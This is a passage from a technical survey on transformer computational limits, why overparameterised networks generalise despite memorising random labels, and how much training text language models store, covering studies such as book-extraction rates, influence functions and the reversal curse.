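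The result for unlimited steps depends heavily on its assumptions. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied an older design that processes the input and the output with separate stacks of layers. Their version used a fixed number format and had no information about token positions. If its output never stops, it eventually repeats the same sequence of distinct tokens forever. It can't imitate an arbitrary computer, however long it writes.

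### How many steps a problem needs

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimums for the number of steps a transformer must write when each attention head takes information only from the highest-scoring position. For parity, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits, so writing out the running parities is the shortest method, up to a constant factor.

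The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. If the number of steps grows more slowly than the input, these fixed bits determine everything the transformer writes, while a constant share of the bits remains free. Flipping one free bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer must be wrong on some inputs. The proof doesn't rule out checking quickly whether every bit is 1, because a single 0 is enough to determine that answer.

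The researchers proved similar bounds for the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and the existence of a path between two points in a network. For multiplication, they also constructed a written procedure that takes about n log n steps, close to their lower bound of order n. The school method takes about n² steps.

The content of the steps matters as well as their number. Amiri and colleagues proved that if a transformer writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots it needs for parity grows faster than any power of the input length n. They also trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote every running parity, or only every second or third one, but failed when the gaps were larger. Dots helped much less, even when there were more dots than input bits.

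These bounds don't carry over directly to the softmax attention of real models. David Chiang and Peter Cholak hand-built a softmax transformer that computes parity with no written steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn a chain of written steps much shorter than the input.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

Most language models today are decoders, transformers in which each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) used this restriction to prove a limit that doesn't depend on whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

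Chen and colleagues studied a chain of lookups. Suppose a text lists the capital of every country, then the country where each company is based, then each person's employer, and ends with a question about the capital of the country where one person's employer is based. The lists appear in the reverse of the order in which the model must use them. While it processes the capitals, it can't tell which one will matter, and it can carry only a limited amount of information forward. They proved that a small decoder with L layers can't follow a chain of L lookups when the input is long enough. A small decoder with L + 1 layers can, and so can a single-layer decoder that writes L steps.

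For this theorem, a decoder with L layers and an input of n tokens is small if H·d·p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)), where H is the number of heads per layer, d the number of values per head and p the number of bits per value. In LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, each layer is 4,096 values wide, so H·d·p is 65,536 at 16 bits per value. A single layer of this width counts as small only when the input is at least 65,536¹⁶ tokens long, or about 10⁷⁷. For two layers, the minimum is about 10¹²³³ tokens.

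*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a similar restriction. It shows that one layer can't reliably combine two lookups, but only when the tables have more entries than the layer has parameters. Both results establish that depth matters in principle, but they don't explain why a real model fails to combine two facts in a short prompt.

### Why training can miss a solution that exists

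Parity shows how large the gap between expressivity and learnability can be. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this gap with average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all strings. On 100-bit strings, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because every flip changes the answer. A majority vote has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

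When attention averages over n positions, one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this difference enough to reverse the output. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position, can do this, but a slight change to the parameters then disturbs the result.

Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility is unavoidable. They measured the average squared change in a network's output after a small random change to its parameters. For a wide enough transformer that computes parity with outputs of 1 and −1, this average approaches about 1 on long inputs, however small the parameter change. It would be the same if the output had collapsed to zero. Settings that compute parity are therefore isolated points surrounded by settings that don't, and gradient descent has little to guide it to them.

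They also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each length and function, and discarded the runs that failed to learn. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Models that wrote out their steps were not fragile even at a length of about 300, because each running parity depends on just two bits, the previous parity and the next input bit. The theorem concerns very long inputs and transformers without the decoder's restriction. It describes the parameter settings, not the path that training takes through them.

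Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that training failed on parity at much shorter lengths. They trained four-layer transformers with roughly three million parameters on eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, so a small lookup table would have been enough to solve the task. Yet in runs with 65,536 training examples, the networks learned neither the parity rule nor the table, and their accuracy on the training data itself was between 50 and 59 per cent. Hahn and Rofin's successful runs show that eight bits isn't a fixed limit, and a longer or different training run might have worked.

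Transformers can learn harder problems if their training examples include the steps. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent trains a one-layer transformer to compose a list of permutations by writing out the steps, though how well this works on longer lists depends on the kind of permutations. Their proof covers only an artificial task and a simplified network. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision could compose permutations in lists of every length in one pass.

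### What the theorems imply for real models

All the circuit results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed size and a maximum input length. Even the distinction between constant and logarithmic precision does not apply to a single model. At 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18, close to the 16 bits that many models use.

The conjectured limit on permutations is also far from being reached in practice. Combining 256,000 moves in pairs takes 18 rounds, and LLaMA 7B has 32 layers. If each layer can carry out one round, a model of that depth has enough layers for any list of up to 256,000 moves, although training might not find the right parameters.

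Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with results from trained models. One theory, which treats every problem in TC⁰ as easy and every other problem as hard, agreed with 10 of 19 results for small transformers trained on a single task, but only 4 of 17 for language models. Across the theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy, as expected if the ceilings are correct but training rarely reaches them.

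The five language models in this comparison were released between 2024 and March 2026 and had to answer without a chain of thought. None passed the 128-bit parity test, which required a score of 90 per cent after correcting for guessing. They also failed to find the majority bit in long strings. Small transformers learned to do this for up to 256 bits, so the architecture can't be the reason the language models failed at it.

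GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size, including parity, when it could reason in writing. Its parameters were the same, and the random strings came from a set of about 3 × 10³⁸, so stored answers can't explain the improvement. The result fits the theory that written steps allow more computation, but it doesn't show which procedure GPT-5 followed.

Real models can compute much less than Turing completeness implies. A chain of thought has to fit into a limited space, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so a written solution soon becomes too long as discs are added. Even a model with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step has just a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without one.

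To check whether a file contains an odd number of ones, a model with external tools only needs to write and run a short program that counts them. The program is the same length for a hundred bits as for a billion, and an ordinary processor does the counting. The limits on a forward pass still apply to how the model chooses and writes the program, but they no longer limit what the whole system can compute.

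## Why networks that can memorise random data still generalise

A network with enough parameters to compute a useful rule often has enough to memorise its training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether standard networks have this capacity by training image classifiers on random labels.

### The random-label experiment

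CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and automobiles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the true labels. They then replaced every training label with a class drawn at random and trained the same designs again with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

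| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

When labels are random, a network can get the training images right only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images is 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Memorising lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the training set when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

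Techniques that discourage memorisation don't explain the good results on true labels. Two of them, a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the images, raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, a network trained with such techniques still memorised 91 per cent of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and puts the corner of one ReLU just before each point. Each unit is zero at earlier points, so setting the output weights from left to right fits one point at a time without changing the output at earlier ones. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

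### Why counting what a network could fit is not enough

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training examples. Classical theory bounds the gap by measuring how flexible the whole family of possible functions is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is

R = E[ max_h (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, E is the average over these random labels, and the maximum is over every function h in the family. If h outputs +1 or −1 and some h can match any labels, R is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound permits any gap. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, runs into the same difficulty.

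These bounds are true but too weak to be useful. A bound that depends only on the network design and the images must hold for both of Inception's training runs. The gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large, even though the gap with true labels was only 14. Explaining the smaller gap requires considering which function training found, which depends on the labels.

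*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that gradient descent reaches zero training error even when the labels are random, so we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that it reaches zero training error.

### No free lunch

No learner can generalise on every kind of data. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen six of them. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so on average it gets half right, the same as a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this result to show that every learner does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings.

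A learner can beat chance on unseen inputs only if some labellings are more likely than others and it prefers the likely ones. Most labellings have no pattern. Writing out yes or no for n inputs takes n bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 20 bits. Fewer than one labelling in a million can therefore be shortened by more than 20 bits. The labellings people care about, such as whether each photograph shows a cat, are in this minority.

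*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites Goldblum and colleagues' finding that neural networks, especially large transformers, also favour functions with short descriptions. This match would explain how one design can succeed on photographs, speech and text, but not where the preference comes from.

### Minimum-norm fitting and benign overfitting

Linear regression shows how training can favour a rule even when no one has built in a preference for one. Suppose a feature s is +1 or −1 and the true label y always equals s. One of the ten training examples has the wrong label. Each training example also has a private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for every other input. The model has a weight w on s, shared by all inputs, and a weight vᵢ on each private feature. It outputs ws + vᵢ on training example i and ws on a new input.

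Infinitely many settings fit all ten labels exactly. One has w = 0 and vᵢ = yᵢ, which is a lookup table with ten entries that outputs 0 for every new input. Another has w = 1 and a single non-zero private weight of size 2, which is the rule plus one stored exception.

Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, which means the smallest sum of squared weights. Each step adds a multiple of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction at right angles to all of those inputs. Every other exact fit includes such a movement, which only adds to the norm. Since an exact fit needs vᵢ = yᵢ − wsᵢ, the sum to minimise is

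w² + 9(1 − w)² + (1 + w)²

The sum is smallest at w = 8/11 (about 0.73), where it is 4.2, compared with 5 for the rule with one exception and 10 for the table. The model therefore reproduces all ten training labels, including the wrong one, and still gives the correct sign for every new input, which statisticians call benign overfitting.

If the labels are random and five of the ten agree with s, the minimum is at w = 0, and the same procedure produces the lookup table. A shared weight is efficient when it helps fit many examples at once, but it has no net benefit without a pattern. The scale of the features also matters. If each private feature is 10 instead of 1, w falls to 0.07, and the private weights do nearly all of the fitting even when the labels follow the rule.

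Zhang and colleagues fitted real images in a similar way with kernel methods, which store every training image with a weight and classify a new image by adding up those weights, each multiplied by how similar its training image is to the new one. The error was 1.2 per cent on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it was 46 per cent when the method compared raw pixels and 17 per cent when it compared the outputs of 32,000 random image filters. The small Inception network, without regularisation, had an error of 14 per cent on CIFAR-10.

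A network's success on new photographs doesn't rule out that it works from stored examples. A kernel method, which does work from stored examples, came within three points of a trained network when it used a good measure of similarity. The random-label experiment alone can't show whether a network relies on the nearest stored examples or learns a rule.

The norm is also an unreliable guide to which solution generalises. On the handwritten digits, preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6 per cent but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

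### Where the preference comes from in deep networks

In a deep network, gradient descent doesn't always lead to the solution with the smallest norm, so the linear argument doesn't directly apply. One alternative explanation, from work by Saxe and colleagues described in the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, is that a network tends to reach the solution it can learn fastest. Examples that share a pattern all push the parameters in the same direction, while each isolated fact pushes them in its own direction, so the network learns the shared pattern faster.

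Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, observed small transformers learning an artificial grammar before memorising particular sentences. Each sentence had six words from a vocabulary of 60, and they kept some word combinations out of the training data. Encoding a sentence takes 35.4 bits with uniform guessing and 20.9 with perfect knowledge of the grammar alone. Early in training, the number of bits needed for seen and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, the two larger models needed fewer than 20.9 bits for seen sentences, which is possible only with knowledge of particular sentences, and became worse at encoding unseen ones. Small networks trained on modular addition can learn in the opposite order, memorising first and generalising much later.

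Another explanation is that the network's design favours simple functions. According to the same essay, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random parameters are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they fit the training data, instead of using gradient descent. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If parameter settings that generalise greatly outnumber those that only memorise, almost any search will find one that generalises. The experiment weakens the claim that gradient descent is essential, though random search is feasible only for small problems.

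### Double descent

Textbooks used to advise against models with too many parameters. As a model grows, its test error first falls because it captures more of the pattern, then rises because it starts to fit the noise. But if the model keeps growing after it is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, the error often falls again. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) attributes this pattern, called double descent, to the implicit bias of training, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

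We can reproduce the effect with a quantity whose true value is always 1. Suppose we measure it as 1 at x = 1.0 and, by mistake, as 1.5 at x = 1.1, and want to predict its value at x = 3.

| Model | Weights | Prediction at x = 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Straight line and two private features, minimum norm | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With two weights, only one line passes through both points, and it has to be steep. With four weights, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest norm puts most of the measurement error into a private feature. Test error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit the data, so that only one exact fit is possible.

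Wilson traces double descent back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with both a linear model and an 18-layer image network. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and colleagues that found curves with any number of peaks, so the curve doesn't always have two descents.

### Bounds based on compression

A bound can distinguish a rule from a memorised table if it measures the function that training found. For a single function chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that its error on n random examples is too low by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Now give every function h a share P(h), with the shares fixed in advance and adding up to at most 1, and let each function fail with probability δP(h). The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least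 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If each function that compresses to b bits gets a share of 2⁻ᵇ, then ln(1/P(h)) is 0.69b. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a gap of at most 26 percentage points. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because it contains all the labels. Its bound exceeds 100 points, so it correctly places no limit on the gap. PAC-Bayes bounds refine the method by using a spread of good parameter settings instead of one, which saves bits.

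A bound on a model's error is vacuous if it is no better than the worst possible result. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous bound for a network with millions of parameters, showing with 95 per cent confidence that its error on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6 per cent. Language models' errors are harder to bound because the tokens in a document depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues first treated whole documents as the examples, but they had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. They then switched to bounds on individual tokens.

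Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the token bounds in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). They measured loss in nats, where an even guess among 50,000 tokens scores about 11 and a typical model scores about 2. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and compressed to 3 bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats. The guaranteed loss is then about 3.8 nats, equivalent to an even guess among about 45 tokens. This guarantee applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed copy of the model.

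In the Pythia family of language models, the guaranteed loss fell as the models grew, partly because larger models' predictions vary less in quality from token to token. Finzi and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed, so larger models also had more data. With a fixed dataset, a bound that counts bits per parameter gets worse as the model gains parameters, unless it also compresses better. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* similarly objects that such bounds can favour smaller models when larger ones generalise better in practice.

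The token bound concerns how well a model would predict the next token if it were drawn again after each context in the training text. A model that had only stored which token followed each context would do badly, so a small gap between performance on the original and redrawn tokens is evidence against that kind of memorisation. The bound doesn't cover contexts outside the training text.

### Is any of this peculiar to neural networks?

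Wilson argues that it isn't. He fits data with a polynomial of degree 150, adding a penalty

Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

which makes the coefficients of higher powers increasingly expensive. The polynomial gives a nearly straight line when the data lie on one, bends when they require it, and can even fit pure noise. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours some solutions without ruling out the others. He also shows that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. He concludes that decades-old theory already explains how a model that can fit noise may generalise.

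This shows that the capacity to memorise is not itself a reason to expect failure. But Wilson chose the penalty on his polynomial, whereas nobody wrote a preference for short descriptions into a transformer. A compression bound can guarantee that a trained network generalises, but it doesn't explain how training produced such a network. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks compress better, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows that the information in a model is limited, but not why.

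Even lookup tables can generalise if arranged in layers. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built networks entirely from small tables, each reading only a few inputs. On several tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these networks did significantly better than chance and came closer to the performance of standard learning methods than a single large table could. Deeper networks did better. The networks could also memorise random data, though this was harder in some respects than memorising real data.

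This is partly because the tables are small. A table that reads eight binary inputs has only 256 entries, so with 50,000 training examples, an average of about 195 share each entry. An entry can store only something its examples have in common, such as their most frequent label, rather than each example separately. The important difference is therefore between tables whose entries each serve one input and tables whose entries each serve many, such as Levesque's grid of single-digit sums.

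### Why storing exceptions can help

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorisation can be necessary for good accuracy, not merely harmless. Many kinds of data have a long tail, a large number of rare types that together make up a substantial share of the data. For instance, a penguin is an atypical bird, and a collection of photographs may contain only one.

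Suppose that 2,000 rare types each account for 1 in 20,000 photographs, or 10 per cent in total. In a training set of 20,000, about 736 of these types will appear exactly once. A learner that ignores every label it can't confirm with a second example won't learn any of these 736 types, which make up 3.7 per cent of new photographs. It can't tell a rare type from a labelling mistake, but if mistakes are uncommon enough, it does better to store both. Storing a single example helps only if the learner can recognise a new photograph of the same type as similar, so a literal lookup table, which needs an identical photograph, would gain nothing.

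Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a learner that has to do both. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule

y = sign(w*·x / √d)

where w* is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", +1 or −1 at random. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, but its score depends both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts.

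A linear model can't do both well. If it found the hidden rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong. Kernel methods have more room, and in this model their behaviour depends on only two numbers, as in the kernel

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ measures the similarity of two inputs. Different random inputs have ρ close to zero, so the squared term almost vanishes, but an input compared with itself has ρ = 1. The squared term therefore acts much like the private features in the regression above, and the other term carries the rule.

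If μ⋆ is too large, the kernel memorises the facts but learns the rule less well. If it is too small, the kernel learns the rule best with a penalty that makes it forget some facts. For kernel regression with squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the ratio at which there is no conflict:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √[ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ]

When a tenth of the labels are facts, this value is about 1.03. The kernel then memorises every fact, and its error on the rule is the lowest this method can achieve with any kernel in the family. But with 100 times as much data, that error falls by a factor of only about 10, compared with about 100 for the best possible learner. It is not known whether any neural network can reach the faster rate while also memorising the facts.

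The researchers also trained networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, in which cats and dogs had their true labels and 1,228 automobiles had random ones. They then froze every layer except the last, which they refitted with different penalties on large weights. With four layers, the version that was best at telling cats from dogs in new images still recalled every automobile's label. With two layers, some conflict remained between generalising and memorising. The task may be easier than the theoretical one, because automobiles look different from cats and dogs, and a network can use that difference to separate the exceptions.

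### What remains unexplained outside the training distribution

All of the compression bounds assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a classifier uses two features, an animal's shape and its background, each scored +1 or −1, and the two always agree in training. Minimum-norm fitting gives each a weight of ½. The classifier is perfect on new examples from the same source, but when shape and background disagree, its output is ½ − ½ = 0. A rule that used only shape and one that used only background would have the same training error and equally short descriptions, so the bound would be the same for both and couldn't be used to predict which would work when the animal appears against a new background.

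A network with a bias toward simple functions may still rely on an image's background instead of the object, because the background may be the simpler cue. Compression bounds limit only the average error, as Barron's theorem does, so a network can still fail on rare inputs.

This gap affects the ordinary use of language models. Finzi and colleagues bound the loss on text from the natural distribution, where the preceding words come from the training documents. When a model writes a long answer, it predicts each token from a context it partly wrote itself, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in those documents. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant, but their theory doesn't provide one.

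## How much language models store, and how stored facts behave

The counting argument shows that a literal lookup table would not fit in a language model, but it doesn't establish how much of the training data a model stores. This is hard to measure because a model may produce a correct answer either from memory or by working it out.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on strings that have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits.

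A language model can compress text, because a token to which it gives probability p takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to encode. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of ½, that token takes one bit instead of 11, and the other ten bits must come from the parameters. For N strings, the total is

bits memorised = 704N − Σ log₂(1/p)

where the sum runs over every token in the dataset.

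The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the amount they memorised levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stopped at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, and the average over 16 model shapes was 3.51. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage.

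Other experiments give different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small transformers learned a table that assigned a random number to each pair of numbers, and stored 2.9 bits per parameter.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge language models can store. They invented up to 20 million people and drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists. These details contain about 48 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They trained the models on biographies written in many different wordings, so the models had to learn the facts rather than one fixed text.

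After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough to hold one person's details in 24 parameters. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two. How likely a model is to store a fact therefore depends on the model's size, how often the fact appears, and what else is in the training text.

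### What an 8-billion-parameter model can hold

Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3.6 × 10⁹ bytes

or 3.6 gigabytes. They put the training text at about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. At four bytes per token, the uncompressed text would be closer to 60 terabytes.

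Counting the text after compression is fairer, because a model that has learned the patterns of English needs fewer bits to store an English sentence. A typical loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits. At that rate, 3.6 gigabytes could hold the details of about 10 billion tokens, or one in every 1,500 that the model was trained on.

The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models at most one four-hundredth of this size, and it is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the estimates for random strings and for facts as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But even if all 16 bits of every parameter stored text, the model would hold only 16 gigabytes, less than a four-hundredth of the 7 terabytes it was trained on. So whichever estimate is right, the model can't contain most of its training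 text, although it could still contain a store of shallow procedures.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on passages of web text with all duplicates removed. Loss on new text began to improve only when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. With very large datasets, the models could still complete some training passages exactly, but they completed unseen passages almost as often. Some short passages are predictable, so a model can complete them exactly without having memorized them.

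### Books that models reproduce

Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to rule out predictable phrases.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, then repeated this at every tenth character. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent for each token. In books published after the models were trained, no passage came close to this threshold except copyright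 notices and famous quotations.

The table shows how much of a book, in per cent, lies in passages that a model completes with at least the given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
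| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Given the first few words of a Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of it. But its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6 per cent, and it had memorised very little of most of the 200 books tested.

Both results are consistent with the capacity estimates. A novel of 80,000 words takes up about 40 kilobytes at 2.9 bits per token, while 70 billion parameters can hold about 31 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. A model that size has plenty of room for a few hundred famous books, which probably appear many times in its training data as copies and quotations, but not for all of that data.

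Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes 2025 experiments that extracted 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. These figures count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed, and GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text.

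*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 85–90 per cent for some books. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the other book studies, disputes this figure because the paper's measure counts matches as short as five words.

Exact matching can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of completing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of completing to within five small edits of the original.

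### Tracing answers to the training data

If a model retrieves an answer, its success should depend on how often the training data contain that answer. Xinyi Wang and colleagues tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2025) with models whose training text is public. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer appeared together in the training data, then compared the counts with the probabilities the models gave the answers. The relationship was strongest for factual questions and weaker for translation and reasoning, where the models' outputs also departed further from the training text.

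In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one document had been missing from training. They applied the method to 5 million documents and two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

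For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers, and many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code.

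This is evidence against stored answers to these mathematics problems, but not proof, because influence functions are approximate and 5 million documents are a small part of the training data. The result is also consistent with a model that stores many narrow procedures. For example, the model may have learned from worked examples how to find a slope, but nothing more general.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

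Each transformer layer includes a small network, called the feed-forward layer, that processes every position separately. Leaving out minor terms, it computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the list of numbers at one position, f is the activation, and each kᵢ and vᵢ is a list of learned weights. Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that this resembles a table. The kᵢ act as keys that respond to particular inputs, and the vᵢ are the values that the layer returns.

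"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and collected the training passages to which each key responded most strongly. Human annotators found a recognisable pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, while in the upper layers they were more often about the same subject. Each key is paired with a value, which makes some next words more likely than others. In the upper layers, the value sometimes favoured the word that came next in its key's passages.

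But an input usually activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and the layer added up their values, weighting each by how strongly its key matched the input. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output was not the top word for any single value. So although each key and its value look like a table entry, the output is usually a combination that no single entry contains.

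Later work traced the recall of particular facts to these layers and developed ways to change a stored fact without retraining the model, according to *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

### The reversal curse

A printed telephone directory makes it easy to find a number from a name but hard to do the reverse. *The Reversal Curse* (Lukas Berglund and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar asymmetry in language models.

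Researchers invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and trained existing models on them, a process called fine-tuning. Some facts gave the name first and others the description first, each in many wordings. The largest version of GPT-3 could then supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had come first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

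The researchers found signs of the same problem with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appears in each order in the training data.

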